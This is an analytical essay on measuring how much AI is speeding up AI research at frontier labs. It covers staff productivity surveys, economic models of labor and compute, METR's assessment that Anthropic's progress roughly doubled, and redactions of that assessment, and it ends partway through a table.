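Code and agent hours are weak evidence of who decides what to do. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how much of their AI research AI performs. Patel reports that Claude "led" more than 26% of that work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February.

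This is a remarkable change in six months, but AI's share of the work cannot be converted directly into a gain in productivity. Suppose a company does 100 research projects of equal size, all led by people. If AI takes over 26 of them and people use the time saved to lead 26 new ones, the total rises to 126, and AI leads about 21% of them. If people instead keep all 100 projects and AI adds 35 minor ones that nobody had thought worth doing, AI's share is higher, at 26%, but the company may have gained much less. A reader of Redwood Research's blog made the general point that measures of this kind don't account for how AI changes what work a company does.

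The share can also understate AI's help, because a researcher who leads a project may still hand most of the labor to Claude. Anthropic's tests suggest that AI helps most with this labor. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the program run faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedups depend on how inefficient the starting program is, and that nobody should expect real training runs to speed up as much.

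Claude's choices about what to do next are less reliable. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time.

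Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher chose badly. On 127 others where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If researchers make a poor choice at one step in five, these rates imply that Claude's suggestion would be better at about 29% of all steps. That could still prevent a good deal of wasted work, but only if the researcher can tell which suggestions to accept. The need to tell good suggestions from bad helps explain why OpenAI's researchers also use agents for very little high-level planning.

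### Asking the staff

The highest estimates of uplift come from the people who use the models. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects respondents would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the low-value extra work that inflates counts of code.

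Four times the output in the same hours would mean work took 75% less time, but the most favorable end of METR's range for its returning developers was 38% less. Part of the gap may be because Mythos Preview was much stronger than the models in METR's trial, and because the most enthusiastic AI users had stayed out of that trial or withheld their best tasks. The rest may be error. Anthropic believes the true figure was "somewhat lower" than four, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

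Even honest people find such estimates hard to make, because they have to imagine doing the same work without AI, which many no longer do. One Anthropic employee said, in remarks the company published alongside the poll, that they had not written any code for about five months. Someone in that position has little recent experience of working without AI to compare with. They are also more likely to remember the afternoon when Claude solved a problem that would have taken a week than the time they spent correcting an agent or working on an unimportant project that AI made easy.

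People's estimates of how much AI helps them also depend on whether they are asked about their speed or the value of their work. METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers in early 2026. The median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

METR examined an earlier Anthropic survey in May 2026 and found it of little use as evidence. Anthropic had surveyed staff for its February 2026 Risk Report, in which it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing of the questions could affect the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of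 the model, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

The company used the February survey as evidence that Claude could not yet automate research, and the March poll to show how much it already helped. A staff survey could therefore be biased in either direction, depending on what the company hopes to show. METR recommended larger samples, finer answer options, and other kinds of evidence that might give earlier warning.

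Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says in the rest of its title that the fourfold estimate, if true, would mean radically shorter timelines. In its August 2026 Risk Report, covered in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said AI had made its research as a whole significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

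A fourfold gain for individuals and a less than twofold gain for the company could both be correct, since faster researchers still share the same chips. But the trials miss the heaviest users and the polls depend on memory, so an uplift of 1.5 and an uplift of 3 are both hard to rule out for a frontier company's researchers in 2026. The companies have better evidence. METR saw some of it for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but to avoid helping its competitors, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

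## How faster researchers translate into faster AI progress

An AI company whose researchers became twice as productive would improve its models less than twice as fast, because it also needs chips to train models and test ideas for improving them. Labor uplift, the gain in researchers' productivity, is therefore larger than the resulting gain in the pace of progress. Lifland and colleagues warn that AI speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold is a much bigger deal than AI making employees 1.7 times as productive.

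In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that AI would have to provide a roughly tenfold labor uplift to double the pace, though this figure depends heavily on how much researchers can achieve without more chips.

### Software is only part of progress

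Cotra measures AI capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers a company has found. A compute multiplier is an improvement in algorithms or data that gives the same result as more training compute. If a better way of filtering data has a multiplier of 2, the company can train an equally good model with half the compute.

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and compute multipliers provide another fourfold gain, so effective compute grows 16-fold a year. Doubling the pace means growing 16-fold every six months, or 256-fold a year. Training compute still grows fourfold, so the multipliers have to provide the other 64-fold, which is three years of ordinary software progress (4 × 4 × 4) in one.

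More generally, let s be the share of normal growth that comes from software, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the two sources add up. If software progress runs x times as fast as usual and compute growth does not change, the overall pace doubles when:

(1 − s) + s·x = 2, so x = 1 + 1/s

If other inputs keep growing at their normal rate, doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires software to improve 3 times as fast if it normally supplies half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two thirds.

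Estimates of s, software's share, vary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Most of the estimates it collects for algorithmic progress range from threefold a year, for pre-training, to tenfold, for everything that goes into a model. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, those rates imply a software share of 0.42 to 0.61 and a required software speed-up of 3.4 to 2.7. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because METR was unsure how much progress had sped up and how much of that was due to AI.

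Multiplying training compute by software gains assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pre-training algorithms had become about 1.5 times more efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for frontier-sized ones. If new algorithms reach their full value only in ever larger training runs, faster research will achieve less than the formula implies unless training compute also grows faster.

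### Researchers need chips to test their ideas

Finding compute multipliers takes experiment compute as well as labor. Cotra combines the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use to describe how several inputs produce one output:

R = L^a × C^(1−a)

R is the speed of software research, L is labor and C is experiment compute, each measured as a multiple of its normal level. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much labor matters. If a is 0.5, 1% more labor raises research speed by about 0.5%. Doubling both inputs doubles research speed, but doubling only one increases it by less.

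If labor and compute have equal weights and C stays at 1, R is the square root of L, so the labor uplift must be the square of the software speed-up. Doubling the speed of software research takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. This gives Cotra's first estimate, a labor uplift of 4 to 9.

The uplift in this formula means every researcher does everything faster. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which Anthropic's researchers experience ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many researchers would help much less, because they would have to coordinate and some steps cannot begin until others finish. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

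Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also distinguishes this kind of uplift from how much longer employees' current tasks would take without AI. If an employee says that this week's work would have taken four times as long, the uplift to use in the formula may be well below 4, because without AI they would have skipped some of that work.

### Why the uplift has to keep growing

An uplift that doubles the pace of progress at first will not keep it doubled. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new compute multiplier takes more work than the last. Companies used to make up for this by adding staff and chips every year. At a faster pace, they use up the easy improvements sooner but still hire at about the old rate, so AI has to provide the extra labor needed to sustain that pace.

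Suppose a company's research staff and experiment compute both triple each year, as Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, and that this growth is just enough to keep software progress steady. If software progress doubles in speed, the company gets through two years' worth of ideas in one, so to maintain that speed its research input has to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. Staff and chips still provide a factor of three, and AI has to provide the other. Since labor has a weight of one half, the uplift from AI has to grow ninefold in a year to do that. An uplift of 4 would have to reach 12 after six months and 36 after a year.

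If the uplift stayed at 4, software progress would start at twice its old speed and gradually fall back. Cotra raises the estimate from between 4 and 9 to "maybe" 10 to allow for several months of faster progress already. Cotra calls this figure very uncertain, but it is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift Anthropic's staff informally report.

Kwa (2026) calculates that AI research would go 5.1 times faster if compute grew eightfold over two years and labor uplift reached about 3.5. The pace of progress would rise far less than fivefold, because that figure includes compute growth that companies would normally need just to keep progress steady. Eightfold growth over two years is slightly less than tripling every year, so most of the gain from compute would go toward harder problems.

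### How much the weight of labor matters

Greenblatt gives labor a weight of 0.55 and thinks software supplies about two thirds of progress. He finds weights as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the labor uplift that would at first double the overall pace of progress, before ideas get harder to find.

| Weight of labor | Software supplies two thirds of progress | Software supplies half of progress |
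|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 39 |

Published estimates differ by about as much. According to Greenblatt, the AI Futures Project's model implies that doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 8. Anthropic said in April 2026 that doubling the pace would require roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, or about 40 if its staff's median estimate of 4 was correct. Greenblatt thinks an uplift of 40 would far more than double the pace. The formula gives a figure as high as 40 only if labor has a weight of about 0.3 and software supplies half of progress.

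Kwa's figure is lower, about 3.5, because it is the uplift needed to double the speed of research alone. Training compute would still grow at its usual rate, so if software accounts for two thirds of progress, overall progress would be only 1.7 times as fast.

A company's spending gives some evidence of labor's weight. If an extra dollar spent on chips produced more research than an extra dollar spent on salaries, the company should move money from salaries to chips until both produced the same amount. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, a company that has found the best balance spends a share of its research budget on labor equal to labor's weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labor's weight were one third, doubling the pace would take an uplift of 16 to 27. But companies may not have found the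 best balance, in which case their spending reflects only how valuable they believe each input to be.

All these figures assume that experiment compute grows no faster than usual. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more chips. With equal weights, doubling experiment compute from its normal level would reduce the uplift needed to triple the speed of software research from 9 to 4.5. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for extra chips lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's rough estimate of 80% to less than 50%.

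### If labor cannot replace chips

The Cobb-Douglas formula has no upper limit. With enough labor, a company could reach any research speed using the chips it already has. Economists use a more general formula, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), when one input may be a poor replacement for another:

R = [a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor can replace compute. Above 1, the two are good substitutes, and at exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, they are complements, so adding more of one has limited use without more of the other. At zero, they must be used in fixed proportions, so extra labor achieves nothing without extra compute.

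If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, the formula describes a project that takes ten days, five spent on researchers' work and five waiting for experiments. A tenfold uplift shortens the researchers' work to half a day, so the project takes 5.5 days and goes 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers would have to wait five days for experiments, so the project could never go more than twice as fast.

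If software supplies at most two thirds of AI progress, software research must run at least 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. No increase in research labor could speed it up that much if the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) is 0.5, the two are weighted equally, and no chips are added. Doubling the speed of software research would raise the overall pace by a factor of at most 1.7.

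If σ is 0.8 instead, the uplift needed is 8.2, not much more than the 6.3 that Cobb-Douglas gives. Cotra's conclusion therefore changes little if labor is a somewhat poor substitute for compute, but if it is a very poor substitute, labor alone cannot double the pace.

METR's estimate is some evidence against a very low σ. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies AI has raised Anthropic's pace of progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about the maximum possible when σ is 0.5. Reaching that maximum would take a practically infinite uplift, so if METR's estimate is right, either σ is higher, labor has a larger weight, or Anthropic's researchers also got more chips than usual.

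### Evidence on substitution

Attempts to measure σ directly have given contradictory results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek using data from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute is a good substitute for labor, the companies should have used much more of it per researcher. They did, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

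But frontier models also grew, so experiments close to their size took far more computation. When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute by how many of these experiments it could run, they found that the price of an experiment had risen faster than wages. Their estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ near zero would make labor and experiments almost perfect complements.

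Which estimate is more accurate depends largely on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If they predict well, a clever researcher can replace a large experiment with several small ones. But if researchers have to test each idea near full size, a shortage of chips soon limits what additional researchers can do.

The data are too weak to show whether labor and compute are substitutes or complements. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They estimated many wages from sources such as job advertisements, and their staff counts included people who did no research. When they calculated the price of compute differently, their higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labor and compute weak complements instead of good substitutes.

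They also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. A wrong ratio would not bias the estimates of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but the estimates could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

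Researchers' experience suggests that chips matter a great deal. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers said the main constraint on faster progress was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so abundant labor would not speed up progress enormously.

Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and their colleagues call the existing estimates of substitution inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies randomly assign different amounts of labor and experiment compute to research teams. Companies could do this more cheaply by varying the amount of AI labor, or simply ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill add that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming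 and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Forecasters could survey managers about the effect of doubling their researchers, but the answers would be more useful for estimating the weight of labor than the elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers makes research 1.41 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) and 1.33 times as fast if σ is 0.5, a difference few managers could detect. Asking about ten times as many researchers would be more useful, because research would be 3.2 times as fast in the first case and 1.8 times in the second. However, managers have no experience of such a change.

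### From labor uplift to the pace of progress

The same formulas show how much a given uplift would raise the overall pace. The table assumes that software supplies two thirds of progress, compute grows as usual and ideas have not yet become harder to find.

| Assumption | Pace with a twofold uplift | Pace with a tenfold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, labor weight 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Cobb-Douglas, labor weight 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
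| Cobb-Douglas, labor weight 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Poor substitutes (σ = 0.5), equal weights | 1.2 | 1.5 |

If AI makes researchers twice as productive, AI progress speeds up by 20% to 40%, depending on which assumption is right. A tenfold gain in productivity makes progress 1.5 to 3.7 times as fast, so people who agree on that gain could still disagree about whether the pace has doubled.

The effect is smaller still if AI speeds up only part of researchers' work. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast raise the overall pace by only 15% to 20%. The gain is smaller because engineering is just one part of research labor and because experiments and training runs also need compute.

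Forethought estimates that if AI fully automated AI research, software progress would initially be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The estimate draws on surveys of researchers, a list of specific gains and a simple Cobb-Douglas model. If software accounts for two thirds of progress and training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, overall progress would be 5.7 times as fast at the median, with a range of 1.7 to about 22.

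## Whether AI progress has in fact sped up

By those formulas, a company whose researchers work several times faster should improve its models about twice as fast as before. Checking whether any company has done so requires a measure of capability that stays consistent for years and covers unreleased models. METR had access to such a measure when it estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Google DeepMind, which keeps its own capability index, had reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress.

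### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyze data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

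*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. The access included measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's own forecasts for a future model. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither tried the unreleased models nor asked to. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable.

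METR chose its own methods but applied them to Anthropic's measurements. If Anthropic had tested its older models less thoroughly than its newer ones, METR's estimate would contain the same error.

The internal records helped most with dates. METR could date a model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which put released and unreleased models on one timeline. Public release dates can misrepresent the pace of progress when companies hold models back for different lengths of time. Suppose a company finishes two models twelve months apart, but releases the first after four months and the second after one month. The releases are nine months apart, so progress looks a third faster than it was.

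### Turning benchmark scores into a rate

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed that index because a single benchmark tracks progress for only a few years before the best models solve nearly all of it. The index joins easy and hard benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing people who sat different exams. In a simple form:

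p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here p is the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model solves, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Suppose a is 1 throughout. An old model solves 50% of an easy benchmark and a newer one solves 73%, which puts the newer model one unit ahead. If the newer model solves 50% of a harder benchmark and the latest model solves 73% of it, the latest model is two units ahead of the oldest, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

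Anthropic's version of the index (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ones. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later line's slope by the earlier one's.

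METR reported the same kind of ratio. It compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| METR's analysis | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment, using all the evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

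In the year to October 2026, Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before. Most of METR's team agreed with the overall judgment that progress had sped up by a factor of about 2. The team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Why the range is so wide

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of models and from its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption gives ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

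The assumption matters because benchmark scores show which tasks are harder much more clearly than how much harder they are. Suppose a company's index rises 15 points in one year and 28.5 in the next, a ratio of 1.9. If a point near the top of the scale represents two thirds as much progress as a point lower down, the second year's gain equals 19 of the earlier points and the ratio falls to 1.3. A researcher can defend either scale, since both rank the models in the same order.

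Anthropic's models have also begun to solve most of the tasks in its benchmarks. In the formula above, a one-unit gain raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on a benchmark that matches its ability, but only from 95% to 98% on one where it already solves nearly all of the tasks. A few faulty questions could hide a three-point gain or create a false one. Kinniment and colleagues have the same difficulty with public models, whose research skills they describe as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

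METR gives two possible explanations for why the ratio drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it adds other developers' models. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. In that case, the lower ratio is closer to the truth. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make them a poor standard for judging Anthropic and leave the estimate of 1.9 intact.

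Anthropic's fairly slow progress for a period before late 2025 could also inflate the ratio. A company that falls behind and then recovers will accelerate even if the field moves at a constant speed.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Talk of an acceleration at Anthropic began with one model, Claude Mythos Preview, months before METR's assessment. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and it scored about 161 on the AECI. Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, had scored about 153. At the earlier rate of roughly 15.5 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months instead of two.

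In the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical document that accompanied the model, Anthropic estimated the change in slope using different break points. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The larger ratio depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview itself, because so little time had passed since the break.

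Anthropic attributed this jump to specific advances that human researchers made "without meaningful assistance from the models then available". The passage appears in a Hacker News thread started by andsoitis.

Another possible explanation is model size. Mythos was a new tier of model above Opus, and moving to a larger size may produce a single large gain while progress within each size continues as before. Claude Opus 4.7, the next model in the smaller tier, fell on the earlier straight trend line, as this explanation would predict. However, Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 partly on the outputs of Mythos. Without that help, Opus 4.7 might have fallen below the line, so its result is weak evidence about the underlying pace.

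Scores from later models can show whether there was a single jump or a lasting change, but only slowly. Starting from 161 in April, the score would reach about 169 by October at the old rate and between 175 and 176 at 29 points a year, a difference of less than seven points. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a public score of 154 with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is about seven points wide. Anthropic has more benchmarks and may measure its own models more precisely, but it still takes several models to tell the two rates apart.

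The best evidence that the change has lasted comes from several newer, unreleased Anthropic models for which METR had scores. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, a person could still argue that Mythos was a single step in an otherwise unchanged trend. The unreleased models score too high to fit that explanation, and adding them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, the figure in the system card for a recent Haiku model, to 1.9.

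Anyone watching only Anthropic's releases could also have underestimated progress. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives results from a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 50.3%, but an unreleased model identified only as "Model 2" scored 62.8%.

### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers cannot see important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of possible bottlenecks and of Anthropic's forecasts. They also cannot see METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration.

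Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

The benchmark estimate and its range are public, so readers can compare them with METR's overall judgment. After seeing the private evidence, METR settled on about 2, close to the 1.9 from the AECI alone, so that evidence cannot have strongly supported a much higher or lower figure. Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

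METR's finding about bottlenecks depends much more on trust. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious obstacle that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The strength of that finding depends on how thoroughly METR looked, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR examined the supply of chips for experiments in detail or simply found nobody who expected it to run short. METR says that readers must rely on its judgment more than would be ideal, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions.

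### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

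A threshold of this kind fills a gap that METR (2026) pointed out in the spring, in its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before being able to automate all of it.

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic put its speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. Benzinga (2026) adds that the company had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

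METR read both versions. It calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

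The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in all of these measurements. Anthropic could have defended saying that the figure was above 2 or below it, and it told the public that the figure was below.

By early November, Anthropic had said in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, concluded from its findings that the company had already met it.

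METR's ratio does not quite establish Cotra's claim, though the claim may be right. METR's word, "plausible", fits the public evidence better. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's average in that period was 15.5 points a year but its best sustained rate was 20, a current rate of 29.5 would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.5 times the best. The policy also covers overall capabilities, whereas the AECI mainly covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers.

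METR published its review 113 days after the date the Risk Report covered. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, the news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and greater organizational investment.

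Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded more impressed a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29 and covered by The News International, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

These statements are compatible. Ideas get harder to find, so a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. Suppose that without AI, progress at Google DeepMind would have fallen to 80% of its former rate, and that AI makes it 1.25 times as fast. The index then rises at the same rate as before, although AI contributes a good deal to every new model. Kavukcuoglu may also have seen changes between October and late November that the earlier figures did not cover.

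A steady index at Google DeepMind is compatible with an acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic may use AI more heavily in its research or may have had more catching up to do, and the two companies built their indexes from different benchmarks. METR's ratio for all developers together is lower, at 1.4, as one might expect if Anthropic had sped up and some of its competitors had not. Google DeepMind's report is a reason to doubt that the whole industry has doubled its pace, but METR did not claim that it had.

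Each company had a model that beat its previous trend, and Anthropic then built several more that stayed well above that trend. If Google DeepMind's next models do the same, its explanation for Argon will be harder to defend, unless its compute has kept growing unusually fast.

### Public measures of the pace

Epoch AI's public index covers many developers and goes back further than METR's comparison. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up less, by 40%, in October 2024. Both changes came at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and expanded reinforcement learning.

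Because of the 2024 acceleration, the rate in METR's earlier period, which starts in March 2024, was probably already fast by older standards. Anthropic's recent pace is twice that rate. The acceleration also shows that progress can nearly double in speed without AI doing much of the research. Chatbots in early 2024 could suggest lines of code but could not run experiments for days.

Even that acceleration does not appear in every measure. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models on three measures. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML.

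Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used a different kind of evidence in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 note for METR. They examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. Companies cannot redact these records, and a newly found software flaw is more clearly useful than a higher benchmark score.

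Discovery rates are still an indirect guide to how fast AI improves. A model slightly too weak to find a certain kind of software flaw finds none, and a slightly better one may find thousands, so discoveries can jump while capability rises steadily. The count also rises when more people start looking. August was also early for this test, because AI systems produced their best-known mathematical proofs that autumn.

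Revenue growth has sped up too. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But most of this increase can occur without any company's growth rate rising. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased.

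For example, if one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The same effect can appear in an index that tracks the best model from any company. The index rises faster whenever a faster-improving company takes the lead, even if each company improves at a constant rate.

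### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic employees disagreed about AI's share. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to code, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

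METR also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen "signs of life". If METR is right about the 80%, most of the gain must have come from AI helping people, as in the skipped experiments.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This largely rules out the simplest rival explanation, that Anthropic began increasing the size of its training runs more quickly. Growth in experiment compute could still be a cause, since it can follow a different schedule.

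Tadepalli's lower figure for the share, less than half, assumes that Anthropic increased experiment compute in proportion to the uplift in labor. Greenblatt gives labor a weight of 0.55, so labor would then account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

Part of this disagreement is about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments only because AI had made its researchers faster, METR could reasonably attribute both the extra labor and the extra chips to AI, since Anthropic would have had neither without it. But anyone who wants to know what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing needs Tadepalli's division.

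The table combines the possible accelerations with these two shares by multiplying the gain over the old pace by AI's share. For example, an overall ratio of 1.9 and a share of 80% give 1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or about 1.7.

| Overall acceleration | Due to AI, if its share is 80% | Due to AI, if its share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
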